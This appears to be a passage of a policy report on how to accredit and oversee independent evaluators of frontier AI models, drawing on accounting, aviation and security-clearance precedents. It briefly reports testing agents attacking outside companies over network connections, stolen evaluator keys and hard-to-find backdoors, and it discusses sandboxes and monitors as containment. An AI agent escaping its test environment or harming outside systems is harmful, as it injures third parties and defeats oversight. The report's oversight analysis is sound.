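Even so, few people outside the field know how to judge this work, and a professional body can start without waiting for a legislature. AEF-1 already exists, while California's criteria are not due until 2028. The body's lack of legal power also limits the harm it can do, because a developer can still hire a good evaluator that the body has rejected.

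### A private accreditor under public oversight

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. A government would give final approval to its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To make capture harder, the paper recommends drawing funding from several sources, choosing many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

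The accreditation would have tiers. A basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. People without a credential could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, on an accredited team. Some of the paper's many coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the first applicants.

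The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. An accounting firm must register with the board before it audits a company listed in the United States. The application covers the firm's clients, fees, accountants, quality controls and disciplinary history. The board normally decides within 45 days of receiving a complete application.

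The board scrutinizes firms more closely afterwards, inspecting those with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers from some of each firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones, to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes the deficiencies it finds in those audits, but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

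For serious violations, the board can fine a firm, bar individuals from the work or revoke its registration. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

Research on these inspections is fairly encouraging. Some foreign governments have blocked the board's inspectors, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He reported in 2016 that the auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's controls. These are indirect signs of audit quality, which nobody can observe directly.

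Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, these auditors did lower-quality work than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. So the departures that critics of entry rules fear can improve quality. But frontier AI testing lacks accounting's large supply of replacement firms.

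But in 2024, after two decades of inspections, the board's inspectors still found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. The true share across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick risky ones. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. A former employee of the board had brought confidential information to the firm, which is a good argument for the cooling-off periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for people changing jobs in either direction.

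Inspecting AI evaluators would be harder than inspecting accounting firms, because accounting inspectors check working papers against detailed rules that AI testing lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. If twelve evaluators each completed ten audits a year and the overseer had one per evaluator repeated, that would add 12 audits to 120, or 10 percent more work for the same scarce specialists. Developers would also have to grant sensitive access twice for each repeated audit. The two teams might disagree without either being wrong, as in the earlier proficiency test. An AI board would also have to inspect sandboxes and access keys, and the accounting board offers no example to follow for that.

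Accreditors have a conflict of interest too if they depend on fees from the firms they approve. If several accreditors compete, evaluators can apply to the most lenient one. The accounting system avoids most of these problems by having a single board, which listed companies and brokers fund through a compulsory fee. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a looser arrangement in which licensed verifiers compete for business from AI companies that opt in. Competition might make verification faster and cheaper, but companies would have a reason to pick the most lenient verifier unless the licensing authority inspected the verifiers' work.

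### A government agency

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) gives government a larger role. It would cover developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

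The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review. It could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to choose what to publish, including how the developer behaved during the review. Evaluators with reduced-safeguard access would need security in proportion to the harm someone could do by misusing that access.

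The government would publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and provide public or pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. To prevent "evaluator shopping", agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. An agency could also penalize a developer whose evaluator was unqualified, not impartial enough, or given too little time or access. In Illinois, by contrast, nobody has the power to disqualify an auditor.

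Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic does have an interest in a mandate, which would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing because it already works with outside evaluators. The size thresholds weaken the charge, since they would exempt most new competitors. The framework's wording is more revealing, because it would "require" developers to engage an evaluator, which Anthropic already does, but says only that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random, which would take the choice away from Anthropic.

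Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block a release based on the results. The evaluator could be a public agency, as in aviation, or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

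The US Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers. Boeing's employees did part of that work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the delegation rules in 2020. The agency had formal authority over the people who checked the aircraft, but Boeing paid their salaries. An AI agency that licensed evaluators but left developers to hire them could end up in a similar position.

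Officials have incentives too. They would tend to be too strict, because they would take the blame if an evaluator they had licensed lost a dangerous model, while few people would notice a test that an unlicensed evaluator never ran. They also answer to politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. The government's framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential in September, when a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to release it.

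The case for an agency is that it can compel access, punish false statements and continue its work without the developer's invitation. Legislators can also limit its discretion. Options in Anthropic's framework include requiring the agency to go to court to impose a penalty, restricting it to a list of specific violations, and giving developers an expedited appeal. The framework includes no similar appeal for an evaluator that is refused a license, although a small evaluator that criticizes the government would need one more than Anthropic does.

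### What useful assessment requires

A trustworthy gatekeeper is no help if the assessments are poor. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes three ways a badly built assessment system can fail. It can overlook the most consequential ways that harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Avoiding all three is also a reasonable minimum requirement for a gatekeeper.

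The center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered their tools. In a study published in 2024, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Vetting auditors more strictly would not have helped job applicants whose employers never ordered an audit.

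For frontier testing, the first condition means that an entry check has to cover containment. The second means protecting the owners of outside systems, whom a gatekeeper made up only of AI companies and evaluators could easily overlook. Giving outsiders seats on an oversight board and requiring that victims be told promptly would both help.

The third condition is the easiest to fail without anyone noticing. A company with a credentialed auditor gains credibility with customers and possibly in court, even if the auditor examined very little. The gatekeeper should therefore require each report to state its limits, as California will for registered auditors.

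### Critics and researchers without a credential

A credential could also become a way to silence people. University researchers or groups hostile to the industry may be unable to afford one, or may not want one from a body they distrust. Companies could then dismiss their findings as unaccredited, or close their accounts. Some of the most useful critics are useful because they don't need good relations with developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

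The main reply is to separate privileged access from ordinary testing. Anyone can buy access to a public model, so nobody should need a credential to test one, and the law should protect people who do so in good faith. A legal safe harbor shields researchers from lawsuits and prosecution, and a technical safe harbor stops companies from suspending their accounts for legitimate tests.

Security researchers already have some legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But a test for bias or toxic output isn't obviously security research. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said laws need to cover such work explicitly.

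*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safe harbors for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive data, and do not otherwise break the law. A court or regulator could judge afterwards whether researchers had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection immediately by publishing permission to test and a commitment not to retaliate.

Who can use a safe harbor depends on whether its conditions concern conduct or status. The paper suggests that a safe harbor could refer to best practices from the new oversight body. An unaffiliated student can comply if that means following published rules, but if it comes to mean holding the body's accreditation, the safe harbor would exclude the people it was meant to protect.

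Good faith shouldn't excuse everything, though. A student who runs a hacking agent on an open connection can harm a real company, as UK AISI's agents nearly did, and the company's owners need a remedy. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recognized that independent evaluation may depend both on exposing people such as auditors to liability and on protecting them from it. A safe harbor that protects evaluators from claims by the model's developer, but not from claims by injured outsiders, would do some of both.

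Even a generously drafted safe harbor would not give critics access to unreleased models or models without safeguards. To test those, a critic would have to join an accredited team or earn a credential, so open criteria and a right of appeal still matter.

### When the tested company pays and chooses

An accreditor can check some facts about an evaluator's independence, such as who owns shares, who used to work where and how much of its income comes from one company, but it can't check whether the evaluator softened its wording in the hope of more work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

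Suppose an evaluator expects future work worth $1 million from a developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90 percent to 50 percent. The harsh report would then cost it $400,000 on average. An accreditor can confirm that the contract contains no payment for favorable results, but this doesn't remove the incentive to write a milder report. If someone other than the developer assigned the work at random, the evaluator's chance of getting another job would not depend on its findings, and a harsh report would cost it nothing.

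The best evidence that it matters who chooses an evaluator comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

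The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether payment or assignment mattered more. Also, no instrument can remeasure a model's danger the way a sensor can remeasure smoke. Still, the original auditors in Gujarat were dishonest despite being qualified professionals.

| Who pays | Who chooses | Example | What could still distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | The tested company | Audits of listed companies | Hope of being rehired |
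| Donors | The tested company | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Hope of being invited back; donors' own investments |
| A pooled industry fee | A public clearinghouse | The Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Companies leaving the pool; a small choice of evaluators |
| Taxpayers | A government, with the company's consent | UK AISI | Dependence on voluntary access; political pressure |

The accounting board disciplines auditors, but the audited company still hires and pays them. Copying this system for AI evaluation would make evaluators more careful without removing the main conflict of interest.

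The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign the audits. Companies would not choose or directly pay their auditors, but the fee is opt-in, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably leave. Making participation compulsory would be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board to assign credit-rating agencies to some of the securities they rated, but Congress then replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

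Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from, and in a specialty such as virology, the only available evaluator may have helped write the developer's own test. In that case, the clearinghouse could publicly disclose the conflict of interest or assign a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. It could also start by assigning more common tests, for which several evaluators qualify.

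An accreditor can therefore certify that an evaluator has no disqualifying ties, but not that its next report will be independent, because that depends on who hires it and who can end its access, which can differ from job to job. It would be more accurate to attest to independence separately for each job, and to withhold the attestation when the tested company alone chose the evaluator and could decide whether to invite it back.

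## Matching requirements to the access an evaluator receives

Whoever vets evaluators has to decide how much proof to ask of each one. A student who only wants to question a public chatbot would be shut out by rules strict enough for a firm that runs hacking agents without safeguards. But if the rules were lenient enough for the student, they would not have caught the failures of 2026. An obvious solution is to make the requirements rise with the harm that an evaluator's access could cause. Anthropic's legislative framework does this for evaluators' security, and the think tank RUSI has tried to sort the risks in detail by kind of access.

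### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues designed the matrix to help developers choose precautions when an outsider asks for access. The rows are kinds of access, and the columns are the paper's seven security risks plus weaponization. Each cell describes how that kind of access could contribute to that risk and rates the contribution. "High" means the attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

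| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponization | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
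| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

For example, the theft rating is high for someone who can read a model's internals, because they might copy the weights directly, and medium for someone who can only send queries, because they would have to train an imitation on the model's answers.

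A separate list gives technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the risks. The recommended controls against stolen credentials are hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, and a mandatory security assessment of the evaluator before the evaluator gets access. The developer is responsible for every technical control and shares responsibility with the evaluator for nearly all the others. This division makes sense when the developer hosts the test, but Irregular and UK AISI ran their own test environments in 2026.

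The matrix is a good checklist for secrecy, but entry requirements would need to cover more. Changing a model's internals gets the most "high" ratings, yet the list of controls has no entry for manipulation. The row for tools and connections includes network access but has no rating for weaponization, although models attacked real companies over network connections in 2026. The ratings also don't depend on what the model can do, so querying a weak chatbot and querying Mythos 5 without safeguards belong in the same row.

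### Grading each property separately

*Frontier AI Auditing* has its own scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, a small team can do the audit if it makes standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. The second level requires accredited organizations, cooling-off periods and income from several sources. At the third, multiple accredited auditors work for years, and someone other than the audited company pays them. The fourth may require security clearances. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two.

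These levels rise with the confidence that readers of the audit need, so they are suitable for setting competence and independence requirements. They are a poor guide to secrecy and containment requirements, because even at the lowest level an auditor can switch off the model's safety filters.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) instead starts from the hazard an AI system poses. It sorts systems into three access tiers for users in general, placing each in the highest tier that any of four axes indicates. The axes are capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose combined with demonstrated safety. Autonomy runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. At level 3, a system acts on the outside world for long periods with delegated authority. Levels 3 and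 4 push a system toward the top tier even if its capabilities alone would not.

A single tier would be too coarse for evaluators, because a laboratory that asks a helpful-only model about viruses, without giving it any tools, would face the same network inspection as a firm running hacking agents. None of these proposals grades an evaluator's four properties separately, so the scheme below is a synthesis. It counts only the harm that access makes possible beyond what any member of the public could already cause.

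The grade for containment would depend on the model's hacking ability, its autonomy and what it is connected to. The grade for secrecy would depend on what a thief could do with the evaluator's keys, documents or copies of the model. The grades for competence and independence would depend on who relies on the report and for what. An evaluator could prove its competence and independence while it tests, because most of the harm from a bad report comes when someone acts on it.

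### Three invented evaluators

| | Five-person nonprofit querying a public model | Security firm running reduced-safeguard cyber tests | Biology laboratory using weights or classified threat information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof needed before access | None | Containment, and secrecy for its keys | Secrecy, at the highest grade |
| Proof needed before anyone relies on the report | Competence and independence | Competence and independence | Competence and independence |
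| Existing system for the access | None needed | None made for this purpose | Clearances for classified information; none for weights |
| Time | None | Hours or days for basic checks; perhaps months for a full assessment | Roughly 154 days for Secret and 265 for Top Secret |
| In the meantime | Start immediately | Provisional approval, with the developer watching | Work on the developer's premises, an enclave, or an interim clearance |

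The nonprofit might try to get around the model's safeguards, but anyone with an account can do the same, so vetting it would protect nobody. The nonprofit does face a legal risk. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* mentions claims that researchers have violated copyright, broken contracts or circumvented terms of service, and notes that some commenters proposed a safe harbor. If a regulator later wanted to rely on one of the nonprofit's tests, it could ask for accreditation for that test or have an accredited group repeat it.

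The security firm is the most urgent case, because firms like it ran many of the tests that harmed outsiders in 2026. An inspection body could check its sandbox, but nobody has yet set up an inspection program for frontier testing. CREST's accreditation would be some evidence of the firm's skill at testing AI products, but not of its ability to contain a model. For now, the best available proof is an outsider's check that the firm follows practices like Anthropic's, which include testing isolation before every run and using a live monitor that can stop the run. Each employee should also have a separate key that expires.

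Testing on the developer's premises does little to contain the agent, and an enclave would hide its behavior, so the most useful interim measure is to have an employee of the developer watch the runs, with authority to stop them.

The biology laboratory needs different proof for its two kinds of secrets. It needs a clearance for classified threat information, and an agency or a cleared contractor would have to sponsor it. ISI's *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances* reports that DCSA's handbook gives a time of 45 days, but that a facility clearance typically takes several months and sometimes a year. ISI sells help with the process, but its estimate is consistent with the rough figures above. Until the clearance arrives, the laboratory could write unclassified questions and let a cleared government employee judge the sensitive answers.

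The laboratory's staff can't get a security clearance for the weights, because the weights aren't classified. The laboratory's biosafety registration doesn't help either, because it covers pathogens, not files. The developer should usually avoid handing over a copy of the weights. An enclave could run a fixed set of questions, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried enclave evaluations with OpenMined's PySyft software only on small systems outside production. For a frontier model, it is more realistic for the staff to work on the developer's machines after a background check. Accreditation could cover the laboratory's fixed tests in the meantime.

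### How provisional approval could work

The US clearance system already lets some people and organizations start work before the full investigation ends. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency decides on a person's interim eligibility as the investigation begins, and that decision generally stands until the investigation ends. Organizations can also get interim clearances. Jones lists three conditions from DCSA's 2021 handbook: the organization has no unresolved foreign ownership, its key managers have at least interim clearances, and it has completed an orientation.

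Under the rules in the eCFR, an organization may temporarily exclude its senior manager from classified information while that person's investigation continues, but it may not do the same with its security officer or the head of its insider-threat program. An AI evaluator could similarly vet the people who control access and monitor test runs first, and its director later.

Provisional approval for AI testing could cover one model, one test environment and a fixed period. The evaluator would first have to pass the quick checks on internet access and keys, and name a person to watch each run. It would lose the approval if it stopped cooperating with the full assessment. The US government likewise withdraws an interim clearance from a contractor that is unable or unwilling to comply with the rules.

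If an assessor misses its deadline, an AI evaluator's provisional approval could continue for as long as the assessor is responsible for the delay. Evaluators would then have less need for automatic full approval. ISOO, the US office that oversees the handling of classified information, declined to create a presumption of approval in the clearance rules because of the potential risk to national security.

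### Cheap access to a dangerous model

Suppose a developer gives a two-person team a key to an unreleased model that is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, with its safeguards off. The team can only send queries, the shallowest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues would place this access at AL1, and Hurel and colleagues consider queries one of the two least risky kinds of access overall. But a thief with the key could use all of the model's capabilities. The synthesis therefore gives the team the highest grade for secrecy, and also for containment if the model has tools.

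The developer can easily limit the damage by capping daily use and making keys expire. The thief who took METR's key used an average of nearly $29,000 worth of model time a day. With a limit of $1,000 a day and keys that expire after a week, a thief could use at most $7,000 worth. That might still be enough for a serious attack, so the team would also need to show how it stores its keys and who would notice unusual use.

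### Subcontractors

An evaluator's approval should not automatically cover the people it hires, because access can spread beyond the people a developer intended, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview.

US clearance rules treat every organization as a separate applicant. A main contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors will see classified information. It can't request clearances for their employees. According to Jones, it must check whether a subcontractor has a clearance and, if not, ask the government to start the process. A federal rule reproduced on the website CustomsMobile lets an organization whose clearance is limited to one contract sponsor a subcontractor for a similarly limited clearance on that contract.

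AI evaluation could borrow most of this, but not the rule that the lead organization must meet the same requirements as its subcontractors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that large professional firms could lead audits, bring in specialist testers, and take responsibility for the whole audit. An accounting firm that never accesses the model shouldn't have to pass an inspection of a sandbox it doesn't own. Under the synthesis, anyone who holds a key or runs a test machine would need approval, and the lead auditor would have to confirm it before work began. A freelance virologist who just writes questions would only need to sign a confidentiality agreement.

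### Government institutes and incidents

The RUSI matrix leaves out testing by governments, but an entry requirement should cover it. Official vetting may already establish much of what a government institute has to prove about keeping secrets. It doesn't establish that the institute can contain an agent, and an agent's attack on a company's computers does the same harm whoever runs the test. UK AISI would therefore need the same inspection as a private firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped the institute make changes after July, could carry it out. Because the center is also part of the government, the institute should publish whether it passed. A government is unlikely to bar its own institute from testing, so if the institute fails, developers should be free to withhold access to models with reduced safeguards until it fixes the problem.

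An approved evaluator that has an incident should not necessarily lose all its access. When DCSA invalidates a contractor's clearance without revoking it, the contractor can't take on new classified contracts but may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. That rule would not suit a containment failure, because the tests already running are the immediate danger. The evaluator should stop every test in the affected environment, but its question-and-answer tests elsewhere can continue. It could resume the stopped tests once someone outside the organization had checked the repair. Hiding an incident should carry a much heavier penalty than having one, or evaluators will learn to search their records less carefully.

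*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a developer's certification automatically drop a level after a material change, pending review. Applying this idea to evaluators could prevent some incidents. A new network setting or a much more capable model would suspend the evaluator's containment approval until someone had checked the environment again. Similarly, a select agent laboratory must amend its registration before it adds an organism.

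### Recognition abroad

A London evaluator would need an American subsidiary to seek a US facility clearance. Cooley GO notes that some companies set up subsidiaries exclusively for US government work, but that would be a heavy burden for a ten-person evaluator. Most frontier testing involves no classified information, so the evaluator could do it without a clearance. It might still need separate approvals from Britain, the United States and the EU, each with its own forms and inspections.

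Governments could recognize one another's approvals separately for containment, competence and secrecy. Containment would be the easiest, because a British inspector's check that a machine can't reach the internet is just as informative in California, and a developer can quickly repeat it. Governments could recognize accreditation for competence through the existing agreement between national accreditation bodies. Secrecy would be harder, since governments are reluctant to rely on foreign background checks. Duplication is a problem even within one government. Under the eCFR, US agencies must not repeat one another's clearance process, and contractors are to report any duplication to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO).

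Hurel and colleagues want countries to make their frameworks compatible so that evaluators don't face contradictory requirements. Britain and the United States could start by recognizing each other's containment and competence checks while keeping their own vetting of staff. Even mutual recognition would not protect a foreign evaluator from an order like the one the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, which applied to foreign nationals regardless of their credentials.

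### Unknown hazards and withheld access

Any scheme that bases requirements on potential harm is partly circular, because one reason to test a new model is to find out how much harm it could do. Toh and Jain want dangerous-capability evaluations to count most in deciding whether a system belongs in their top tier, but an evaluator would still be waiting for permission to run those tests. They suggest that a system that hasn't yet been shown to be safe could go one tier higher until there is evidence that it is. Evaluators could treat each new model as one grade more hazardous than its predecessor.

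An evaluator also knows some of the hazard before the first run, such as whether the model will have tools, how long it will work unsupervised and what its machine can reach. An evaluator that builds its sandbox to the strictest grade can reuse it for the next model without losing days at the start. When a later model needs a new check will remain a matter of judgment, since *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification.

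A harder problem is that developers could avoid the strict grades by offering less access. A company might give evaluators only the public version of its model, with every filter on, and then advertise that outsiders had tested it. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't make up for the lack of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through queries, even with the full training data.

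Regulators could respond by setting a minimum level of access. Charnock and colleagues read the EU code as already requiring at least AL1, which includes helpful-only models. A developer could also reduce what an evaluator has to prove by hosting the test itself, which would be better than withholding the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may hesitate to draw such inferences, so the body that approves evaluators should publish the refusals itself.
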